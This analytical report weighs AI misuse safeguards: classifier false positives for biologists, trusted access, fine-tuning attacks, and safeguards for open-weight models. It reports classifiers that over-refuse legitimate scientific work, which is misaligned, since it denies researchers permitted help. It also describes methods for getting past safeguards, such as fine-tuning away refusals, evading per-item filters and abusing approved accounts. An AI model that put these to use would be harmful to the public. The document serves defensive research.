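Wrong blocks could still be worth accepting if the harm prevented were large enough. Suppose each one costs the user $5 in lost time, and each malicious conversation has a one in a million chance of leading to a $1 trillion catastrophe, for an expected harm of $1 million. Moving from the loose setting to the middle one costs about $150,000 for each extra malicious conversation caught, well below the expected harm, but moving from middle to strict costs about $5.6 million. The strict setting would also be worth it if the chance of catastrophe were ten times higher, and nobody knows that chance to within a factor of ten.

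The same arithmetic explains why companies can't ban everyone a classifier flags. They can instead send flagged conversations to a second, more careful check. If that check cleared 99% of the harmless ones, only 500 harmless conversations a week would still be blocked. It would probably clear fewer, because the harmless conversations that reach it are the ones that look most like misuse. Many of those would come from people who work on dangerous pathogens for a living.

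### What an average refusal rate hides

Suppose that specialists such as virologists and toxicologists account for 0.1% of conversations with a company's model, and that the classifier blocks half of their conversations and nobody else's. The company could truthfully report that its classifier blocks only 0.05% of all conversations, even though a virologist would find the model close to useless.

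Published figures are about this size. For the 2025 version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues reported a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on real traffic. The 2026 version flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial. This is a big improvement for most users, but the company in the example would also report 0.05%, so we can't tell from this figure how specialists fared.

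The researchers also used ordinary conversations to choose their cutoffs. For several designs, they set the classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Presumably few of these conversations were about users' work on viral proteins.

False alarms are much more common on harder questions. In the 2025 test of rapid repair described earlier, Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked roughly one in five advanced biology questions. That rate is probably a better guide to a biologist's experience than an average over all users, although the test questions weren't a random sample of a biologist's usual questions.

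Refusal rates also depend on what the developer counts. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's classifiers, including those for chemistry and cybersecurity, would trigger in under 5% of sessions. Because a session can contain many exchanges, the rate per session can be much higher than the rate per exchange. If each of 100 exchanges had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 5% of sessions would have at least one flag.

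### Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. A less capable model answered them instead, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. Anthropic calls switching to the less capable model a fallback.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that set off the classifier "sometimes comically" broad but defended the decision. He argued that the practical alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. This argument is good for most users, but biologists got Opus for nearly every work question, so they gained little from Fable 5 in their work. They were no worse off than before its release, but they fell behind colleagues in other fields.

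On 7 August, Anthropic announced a more precise classifier. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asking experts inside and outside the company for comments, and then retraining the classifier on new examples. In the company's own tests, fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85%. The change mostly helps people who want to understand a lab result, a symptom or their biology homework, and it also helps doctors with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

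An 85% cut in fallbacks could leave specialists no better off. If specialists caused 15 of every 100 fallbacks at launch and the new classifier removed only the other 85, the total would fall by 85% with no change for specialists. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, describes the improvement more narrowly than the August announcement did, as 85% fewer blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Requests about life sciences research and development still go to Opus.

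The September announcement also suggests what those researchers are missing. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Anthropic used it to design proteins that bind to 12 targets in the body or in pathogens, an early step in developing many drugs. Two outside organisations tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. One target came from the Nipah virus, which often kills the people it infects. A scientist who asks Fable 5.1 for the same help gets a response from an Opus model instead.

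#### The safety margin

Anthropic wants the classifier to block requests that are clearly harmful or dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes). Anthropic also deliberately blocks a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless but close to the dual-use ones.

A margin helps against attackers who disguise what they want. Suppose a classifier gives a harmful request a score of 90 out of 100, and an attacker rewords it until the score drops to 70. A cutoff of 60 still blocks the request, but a cutoff of 80 doesn't. The lower cutoff also blocks every harmless request that scores between 60 and 80.

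At launch, the margin covered nearly everything in biology that wasn't already dual-use or harmful, but the August update narrowed it. Anthropic says the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which would allow a narrower margin without reducing protection. But it didn't publish how often the new classifier misses harmful requests, and said only that it would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk. Any red-teaming of the June classifier is also weaker evidence about the August one.

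Anthropic describes the remaining false positives as very low-risk requests that fall inside the margin. It doesn't count it as a mistake when the classifier sends a vaccine researcher's virology question to a weaker model, because the classifier is meant to do that. By that definition, the company could eliminate all false positives and still block virologists. Its example of dual-use science is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Blocking a similar project today would probably count as correct, though most people would call the work legitimate medicine.

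### The CDC case and OpenAI's opposite choice

The most prominent reported case of a serious false positive involved the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with CDC researchers who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The Next Web goes further and says Claude blocked them, but it relies on the same investigation, so the two articles are not independent evidence. Neither outlet identifies the model, describes the request or says whether the interruption affected the response to the outbreak.

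Fable 5 may well not have been involved. *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say* (Stobbe, 2026) described an outbreak aboard a cruise ship in early May, a month before Fable 5 came out. If the researchers ran into the problem in those first weeks, they were using an older model, whose classifiers were meant to be much narrower.

False positives become both more common and more harmful during an outbreak, because many people with good reasons suddenly start asking about the same dangerous pathogen. A yearly average would hardly show this.

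By contrast, OpenAI executives were reluctant to have models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers, according to Digital Trends' account of the investigation. Digital Trends also reports that after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users began asking it about poisons and biological weapons. Experts later read some of the conversations and judged part of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in these conversations, but only after the users had received answers.

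Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, defends the company's choice in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, saying it accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution". I don't think the public evidence shows that either company chose wrongly, because nobody has published a measurement of the harm from OpenAI's answers or the research that Anthropic's blocks delayed.

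### Gaps that attackers can use

Developers under pressure to cut false positives can do it in ways that help attackers, who may then need no jailbreak at all.

Developers can leave a subject outside the classifier's scope. Anthropic's classifier, for example, let the toxin research through by design. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes some of this work as the automated design of toxic venom peptides. There is a good reason to allow such research, since venom has already led to the drug captopril, but the exemption also covers attackers interested in toxins. Narrowing the scope can also look like better accuracy. Anthropic's cyber safeguards interrupt Fable 5.1 users about 60% less often than before, partly because the company now lets the model search for software flaws.

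Developers can also set the cutoff loosely. If a company lets a classifier refuse at most 0.1% of ordinary conversations, it has to accept whatever detection rate that allows. In the invented example, a company with a 0.05% limit would miss two malicious conversations a week, compared with one every two weeks at the middle setting. But a classifier with a low refusal rate can still be effective. The 2026 Constitutional Classifiers refused less than the 2025 version and held up better against red-teamers.

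Exemptions for approved customers are more precise, but they can spread, so their safety depends on keeping track of who has them. Anthropic told applicants for its rare disease research grants that projects likely to run into the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. The eleven months of unfiltered contractor chats also began with an exemption. iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian account of the company's August Risk Report, says that Anthropic had meant the setting that switched off the classifiers for its own employees only, but it ended up covering outside contractors as well.

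The fallback model can also help an attacker. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, all of the biological cases in Anthropic's September report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. This would be expected if the strict classifiers on the strongest models worked. But people with worrying projects still carried on with models that Anthropic considers safe enough as substitutes. The pox virus grant application mentioned earlier came from Opus 5, the model that now answers Fable 5's blocked biology questions.

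The worse Opus 5 is at biology than Fable 5, the more a fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 5 hinders both attackers and scientists who are blocked by mistake. Anthropic says the gap in ability is large enough to matter for weapons, but its public benchmarks don't show how large it is. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. Opus 5 did the work whenever the biology safeguards stepped in during Fable 5's test, so the scores don't show how well Fable 5 would do without them.

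### Trusted access as a reply

If the text of a request doesn't show whether it came from a vaccine researcher or an attacker, the developer can check who is asking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all do this through trusted access programmes.

| Programme | Who can join | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life-science professionals | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research |
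| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions that have a service agreement with OpenAI | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind preview | Selected organisations that do health or life-science research and have strong security | A model built for life-science research |

Anthropic developed its programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026. Only the biology safeguards change for these participants.

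OpenAI concedes on its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* page that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. Before granting access, the company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and the intended use. It still blocks weapons-related answers and monitors for abuse. Its first GPT-Rosalind customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Through its Rosalind Biodefense initiative, OpenAI also funds access for trusted developers of defences against biological threats.

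Using a looser filter for approved users could greatly reduce wrong blocks. Suppose specialists have 10,000 conversations a week and the ordinary classifier wrongly blocks half of them. If the company approves the people behind 9,000 of these conversations, and the looser filter blocks only 5% of those, wrong blocks fall from 5,000 to 950. Suppose also that one of the week's ten malicious conversations comes from an approved account, where the looser filter has a 60% chance of catching it. The company then misses an average of 0.85 malicious conversations a week, up from 0.5.

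That is a good trade if attackers don't move to approved accounts. If they learn that those accounts face weaker filters and half of the ten malicious conversations move there, the company misses 2.25 a week. In those five conversations, attackers would also be using a model with more of its biological abilities unlocked. The safety of trusted access therefore depends heavily on how hard it is for malicious users to get approved accounts.

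#### Stolen accounts and insiders

A company that has vetted a scientist still can't be sure who is using the scientist's account. Thieves have more reason to steal an approved account than an ordinary one. In 2026, contractors got hold of a key to Mythos Preview, which showed that outsiders can reach a restricted model through chance access and a little initiative. Developers can require stronger logins and watch for sudden changes in the topics of an account's requests.

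Insiders are harder to stop because they are who they claim to be. Many of the working scientists in Anthropic's biological misuse cases would pass a check of their qualifications. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company's threat report, which links these cases to state actors "who routinely evade our access controls". The institutional checks Anthropic recommends would catch some of these scientists, but not a trusted employee of a respectable laboratory who has decided to do harm.

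Catching a dishonest researcher takes monitoring, and Anthropic calls for stored data in its threat report. But in September the company announced a system for business customers that stores their data on cloud servers they control and, by default, leaves any human review to their own staff. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Automated detection continues under the new system, and many businesses have good reasons to want the privacy. However, the first person to look at a dishonest researcher's flagged conversation could be a colleague. If Anthropic extended this arrangement to its approved biologists, it would be trusting their employers to investigate them.

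#### Who gets left out

The rules that keep impostors out also exclude legitimate researchers. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, although Anthropic says it wants to add partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. To request an application for OpenAI's special access programme, a scientist has to contact their institution's account representative at OpenAI, so the institution has to be a customer already. A university laboratory in a country where an outbreak has just begun may not have a representative or the time to find one.

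Excluding researchers is unfair, and it also weakens the safety argument, because they can't use the model to develop vaccines or track an outbreak. Some will switch to a model with fewer safeguards, where there may be no developer monitoring use. Companies could reduce the problem by approving public-health agencies before an emergency and by accepting a recognised biosafety committee's endorsement in place of a commercial contract.

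### Data that would settle the dispute

Developers would need to publish false positives for specialists separately from everyone else's. An independent group could recruit 400 working virologists, toxicologists and drug designers at random, from rich and poor institutions, and ask them to use a model for a normal week's work. A sample of that size would be enough to estimate the share who hit a block to within about five percentage points. The group should also record whether the fallback model's answer was good enough and how many hours the scientists lost, because a refusal rate doesn't distinguish a ten-second delay from a block that ends a project.

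A developer that reports a classifier's false alarm rate should also report how often the same version misses harmful content, ideally at several cutoffs, because a company can make either number look good by letting the other get worse.

The useful figures for trusted access are how many people applied, how many the company approved in each country, how long approval took, and how often the company found misuse or a stolen account. Finding no misuse would prove little at first. By the same statistical rule that applies to red-teaming, if 300 approved users show no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, even if monitoring catches every case.

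Testing the checks directly would be quicker. Outside testers could apply with invented credentials, and some approved scientists could agree to hand over their accounts or pose as malicious insiders. The tests would use a harmless subject that the developer treats as forbidden. If nearly all the impostors were rejected and the monitors caught the rest within days, the developer could loosen safeguards for specialists at little extra risk. If one in five got through and kept working undetected for a month, the developer would have to treat every approved account as a way around its classifiers.

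## Fine-tuning access

Fine-tuning access lets customers change the model itself, whereas trusted access changes the filters around it. A customer uploads examples of requests with the answers it wants, and the developer trains a private version of the model on them. Businesses do this, for example, to teach a model their house style or to make it sort documents into their own categories. The private version normally stays on the developer's servers, so the customer doesn't receive its parameters.

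A model learns to refuse through training, so more training can make it refuse less, even if nobody intends that. The other safeguards are outside the model, and the developer can keep them on.

| Safeguard | After a customer fine-tunes the model |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | May be much weaker or gone |
| Classifiers that read requests and answers | Still run, but the answers may differ from those they learned from |
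| Classifiers that read the model's internal activity | Still run, but the training may have changed that activity |
| Account monitoring, bans and identity checks | Still work |

Fine-tuning access most weakens the claim that harmful help is hard to get. Customers can't fine-tune GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's platform, but if they could, the monitoring system might have to prevent misuse without any refusals from the model. In the tests described earlier, that system missed about one in twenty biological cases and one in five cyber cases.

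Fine-tuning access could weaken or strengthen the claim that attackers will be deterred or exposed. A model tuned to stop refusing is like a universal jailbreak, because the attacker only has to create it once and can then reuse it. But to create it, the attacker has to open an account, pay, and give the developer a copy of the training data, which leaves more evidence than most jailbreakers do.

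Fine-tuning access also makes safeguards harder to repair, because better refusal training in the next model does nothing for versions that customers have already tuned. A better classifier can protect all of those versions at once. The initial estimate of what the model can do without safeguards may also be too low, because fine-tuning can add capabilities. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, which reached a record score on a software engineering benchmark after training on expert demonstrations.

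### What researchers have found

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples for less than $0.20, and the model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Safety training is far cheaper to remove than to add, since developers may use thousands or millions of examples to make a model safe.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less severely. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training as it learns a new task, or that training it to be more helpful makes it less likely to refuse. Later research found larger effects in some models. *HyperSafe* (2026) cites a case in which training on entirely harmless data raised the rate of harmful responses from under 5% to over 40%.

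An honest business could therefore weaken its chatbot's safeguards without noticing, and users could exploit this. Vetting the business wouldn't prevent it. OpenAI also can't always identify the users responsible, because it recommends that businesses label each user individually but doesn't require it.

By 2025, OpenAI and Amazon were screening customers' training data. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen et al., 2025), a study led by FAR.AI, showed that fine-tuning could still remove models' refusals. It tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic customers could tune at the time, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. A training job cost about $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. The tuned models scored close to the maximum for harmfulness on 60 test requests, and three of the four OpenAI models checked did about as well as before on a test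 of general knowledge. Defenders therefore can't count on fine-tuning to reduce a model's abilities the way jailbreaks often do.

The harmfulness score measures how specific and convincing an answer is, so a high score doesn't prove that the instructions would work. The models were fairly weak by 2026 standards, and Claude 3 Haiku came out before the classifiers Anthropic introduced with Opus 4. The study is strong evidence that a determined customer can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, but not that the newer classifiers would fail.

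The evidence from 2026 adds little about closed models. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 8B lost their refusals after brief training through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service. Both are 2025 models that anyone can download, so an attacker wouldn't need the service.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) argued in a policy brief that closed models with fine-tuning access carry risks much closer to those of open models. This is right about refusals, but it understates the control that the developer of a hosted model still has, including the power to delete a tuned version.

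### The limit of checking one item at a time

Many checks on fine-tuning classify a single training example, or a single exchange with the finished model, as harmful or harmless. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows that such checks can't be enough, however good they are.

A filter that checks items one at a time can't detect harm that lies in the pattern across them. If it flags 1% of the items that honest customers submit, and an attacker's items are individually just like theirs, it will flag 1% of the attacker's items too. Making the filter stricter raises both rates together. Adding up each customer's flags doesn't help, because that works only if attackers set off more flags per item than other people.

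The argument rests on two assumptions:

- Developers allow some harmless tasks that involve harmful text, such as translating or classifying it.
- A model's ordinary answers vary in wording or content.

Both are realistic. A developer could ban all harmful text, but then nobody could use the model to moderate a forum. Banning harmful text only from the training data didn't solve the problem in the experiments.

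Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested the argument on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose screening accepted their data. In the attack's best result, the tuned model correctly answered 98.4% of 61 forbidden multiple-choice questions about improvised explosives. It still scored 96.7% after the researchers added their own monitors for policy violations and suspicious behaviour. The same monitors blocked about 66–77% of exchanges in two older attacks, so they weren't simply weak.

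This result applies only to filters without memory. Checks that examine a whole dataset or an account's history might still work, though Davies and colleagues found early signs that attackers could make such checks harder too. They also say their attack isn't the most practical one available.

The answer to a multiple-choice question with four options gives at most two bits of information. If English text carries roughly one bit per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take about 1,500 such answers. An attacker who needed that many requests would give account monitoring much more activity to examine. Davies and colleagues think their approach extends to free-form answers but didn't test this.

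### Defences

#### Screening the data and changing the training

Screening training data is cheap and catches careless attackers. Microsoft stops a training job if it finds too much harmful content in the data, and tells the customer which categories caused the failure. That helps honest customers correct mistakes but also gives attackers some feedback.

The developer runs the training, so it can add safety examples to the customer's data, limit how far the model moves from its original behaviour, or repair the model afterwards. *HyperSafe* proposes leaving the tuned model unchanged and attaching a small network that scores each request for safety, which avoids damaging what the model learned from the customer's data.

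Combining defences doesn't guarantee that they will stop an attack. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack on GPT-4 that got past a combination of data screening, added safety examples, testing after training and output classifiers.

#### Testing the tuned model

OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists categories including hate, violence, self-harm and "illicit" advice, with shoplifting as the example. None mentions biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Questions about weapons may count as illicit advice, but passing that category overall reveals little about the few answers that could contribute to a catastrophe.

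Safety test results for fine-tuned models can also be unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 tuned versions of two models to see whether safety scores were repeatable, and concluded that fine-tuning makes models less safe and their evaluations less consistent. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that a model had failed the safety tests even though an earlier run with the same data and settings had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

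*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested a more thorough check. An AI agent read the training data, questioned the model before and after tuning, and chose further tests based on what it found. The researchers had it audit eight malicious models that had passed OpenAI's existing checks and five harmless ones, 20 times each.

| What the auditor could use | Malicious models caught with no false alarms | Caught with 1% false alarms |
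|---|---|---|
| A standard safety benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Data, both models and a benchmark it could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these plus data summaries and its own code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The headline detection rate of 56.2% is fragile. It allows a 1% false alarm rate, which is just one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models, and avoiding that one would have cut detection to 6.2%. The slightly simpler auditor looks more dependable. Some false alarms were also partly right, because harmless training had accidentally weakened the model's safety.

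Even so, an auditor this good would be useful. If one tuning job in 1,000 is malicious, then out of 100,000 jobs the auditor would catch 56 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, few enough for people to review. The auditor would be much less useful if attackers could keep trying under new names. With three independent attempts, they would have an 82% chance of getting at least one job through.

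Safeguards also hindered this defence. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor because the safeguards on the stronger Opus 4 stopped it from working with weapons content and ciphers.

#### Monitoring use

Output classifiers matter more once fine-tuning has removed a model's refusals, but a developer can't assume they work as well on the tuned model, because the customer may have changed how it expresses answers. Classifiers that read internal activity need particular care because they were trained on the original model's activity.

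Companies have begun to check for misuse across multiple exchanges. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across related requests, whereas the existing safeguards for the customers it covers judged each request separately. Anthropic's new system for business customers analyses a rolling window of traffic, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that the company hasn't disclosed the window's length. Both systems address the weakness that Davies and colleagues identified, but an attacker who spread requests over a longer period than the window might still escape detection.

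#### Restricting customers and kinds of tuning

Developers can offer fine-tuning only to vetted customers, which has the same strengths and weaknesses as trusted access. They can also limit what customers control. In reinforcement fine-tuning, for example, the customer supplies a grader that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the developer has to check the grader as well as the examples.

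The safest restriction is to offer fine-tuning only for models too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards. Murphy and colleagues recommend that developers argue that a model is this weak before releasing it for fine-tuning.

### What developers now offer

The leading developers mostly keep fine-tuning away from their most capable models.

| Service | Models customers could tune | Conditions |
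|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own platform, June 2026 | GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini | Existing customers only |
| Microsoft's reinforcement fine-tuning, June 2026 | o4-mini and GPT-5 | GPT-5 by invitation only |
| Google Cloud, July 2026 | Gemini models including 3.5 Flash | Google Cloud customers |
| Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock, mid-2025 | Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon screened the training data |

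OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped new customers from creating tuning jobs in May 2026 and will stop everyone else on 6 January 2027. Tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o means 14 January. OpenAI gives no reason in its timeline, so the closure isn't evidence that it considers fine-tuning too dangerous. For now, reinforcement fine-tuning is available only for o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide.

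The argument that a model is too weak to need safeguards is hardest to make for Microsoft's offer, because it includes GPT-5, and OpenAI added checks for hazardous biology and chemistry when it introduced that model. According to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* page, Microsoft gives access to GPT-5 by invitation only. This limits the number of possible attackers but makes the safety of the service depend more on how Microsoft chooses whom to invite.

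Google has gone further in opening recent models to ordinary customers. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash, from the company's smaller and cheaper line, in its examples. Customers can have the tuned model evaluated automatically, but this is optional, and the example measures fluency, not safety. When Murphy and colleagues tested Google's cloud service in 2025, it didn't screen training data for harmful content.

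Safety documents mostly cover the models that developers release themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases and reviews for research, internal deployment and external deployment, but no separate stage for models that customers have changed. This matters little while OpenAI keeps its strongest models out of its tuning service. However, the red-teaming results for GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and Astra described earlier don't necessarily apply to tuned versions, whichever company hosts them.

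### What a developer would have to show

A developer that wanted to offer fine-tuning on a dangerous model should assume that customers can remove every refusal. It could put a version of the model that answers all requests behind its classifiers and account checks, then have a red team attack the whole system. If evading those safeguards still took enough effort to keep the estimated risk within the developer's limit, the developer could still argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, even without refusals.

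That test leaves out customers who fine-tune the model. A second red team should get fine-tuning access, a realistic budget and permission to submit any training data. The developer should publish how many jobs the testers submitted, how many it blocked, and how much time and money they needed to get reliable help with a full set of harmful questions. Outside specialists should also fine-tune the model on the best data they can legally obtain, to see whether its dangerous abilities increase.

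Models tuned by honest customers need a different test. The developer could pick 300 of them at random and check that the classifiers still catch a standard set of harmful exchanges at the usual rate. If the classifiers did so on all 300, they would probably fail on fewer than 1% of such models. The developer should report separately how many of the 300 answer some requests that they refused before tuning, since Qi and colleagues' results suggest that some will.

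Finally, it should regularly send every tuned model a harmless test request that the classifiers are set to block. A wrong setting left Anthropic's contractor traffic unfiltered for eleven months, and a service with thousands of private models has many more places where the same mistake could happen.

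## Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), it gives up almost every safeguard that runs on its own servers. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and train it further. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this loss is permanent.

| Safeguard | After the developer publishes the weights |
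|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stays in each copy until somebody trains it out |
| Classifiers | Run only if the person or company hosting the copy wants them |
| Monitoring, bans and identity checks | Don't reach people who run their own copies |
| Repairing a jailbreak | Helps only where people choose to install the new version |
| Withdrawing the model | Impossible once people have copies |

The largest open models are far too big for a home computer, so many people run them on rented machines. Some hosting companies could fill part of the gap by adding filters, but an attacker can pick a host that doesn't use them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, also notes that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year or less.

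An open-weight developer therefore has to argue that its model can't help with severe harm even after attackers train it to, that nobody can easily give the model the ability it lacks, or that the model adds little to what people can already use. It can't argue that harmful help is hard to get from the model, that attackers risk being detected, or that the developer will fix broken safeguards quickly.

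### Worst-case testing of gpt-oss

Developers used to justify open releases by reporting how often the model refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are weak evidence of safety for an open-weight model, because an attacker can train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to build the most dangerous version they could of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025.

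The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges. They compared both versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both fields.

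| Test | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better than o3 on one test, worse on the other three |
| Biology tests run with SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, and 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Below o3, with no clear gain from the extra training |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints |

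OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. It adds that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, and few criminals could match the budget. The hacking result is also informative because the researchers explain why the model failed. It mostly managed its time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up too early, and more hacking practice didn't fix these general weaknesses. But the training data contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and the researchers gave the model only simple tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model.

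The conclusion also has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model. A closed developer can revise its estimate and change its safeguards, but an open-weight developer has to predict what other people will later be able to add. Recent Chinese models show why that is difficult. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. According to KrASIA, co-founder Tang Jie said the newer model's gains came from further training on the same 743-billion-parameter base. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this training included practice at finding software flaws. Z.ai has far more expertise than a criminal gang, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's test. But a safety test of GLM-5.2 in June could have been accurate about what most attackers could do with it and still have missed how capable further training would make the same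 base by August.

### Training that resists tampering

If a model is capable enough to be dangerous, its developer could try to stop attackers from training away its safeguards. Researchers proposed several ways to do this in 2024. One, called TAR, simulates an attacker's training while the developer is still building the model, in order to train the safeguard to withstand it. Another, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous subjects.

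*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred steps of further training (a step is one small update to the parameters) were consistently enough to undo these methods. The team left TAR out of its experiments because the method was expensive and delicate. Two earlier studies had found that TAR resisted further training poorly and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. Even without an attacker, circuit breaking's protection soon wore off when the team trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

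### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Safety training added at the end mostly hides a model's dangerous knowledge, so a little more training can uncover it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning the material in the first place. They searched the training documents for terms linked to dangerous biology and used a classifier to decide whether to remove each document containing at least two. A stricter version removed all of these documents without the classifier, about 8–9% of the total. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

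The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The filtered models knew much less about dual-use biology but did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the earlier safeguards could withstand.

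However, that attack took only about 17 hours on two processors and used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the models' original training. We can't tell from it how well the filtering would resist the million-dollar attacker in OpenAI's study, though such an attacker would also have to find much more text on the subject. The models were also about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, and the questions tested knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project.

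The bigger problem is that a model can use information it never learned if somebody puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that non-experts would find hard unaided but easy with the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together.

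O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model offers limited uplift if a person could find and read the same material. This is reasonable for a single fact in an abstract, but less convincing when an attacker needs help comparing fifty papers and understanding why an experiment went wrong. OpenAI's researchers gave gpt-oss a browser because browsing had raised biology scores in their earlier work.

Partial filtering may also achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology sources in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Filtering is probably much harder to apply to hacking, because hacking well takes the same programming skills that developers want their models to have.

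### What the 2026 releases can do

The argument that open models lack dangerous abilities has become much weaker for cyberattacks. AISI and CAISI, its US counterpart, jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that it helped with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing. It was still well behind leading US models on ExploitBench, scoring 32% against their average of 76.2%, according to CAISI.

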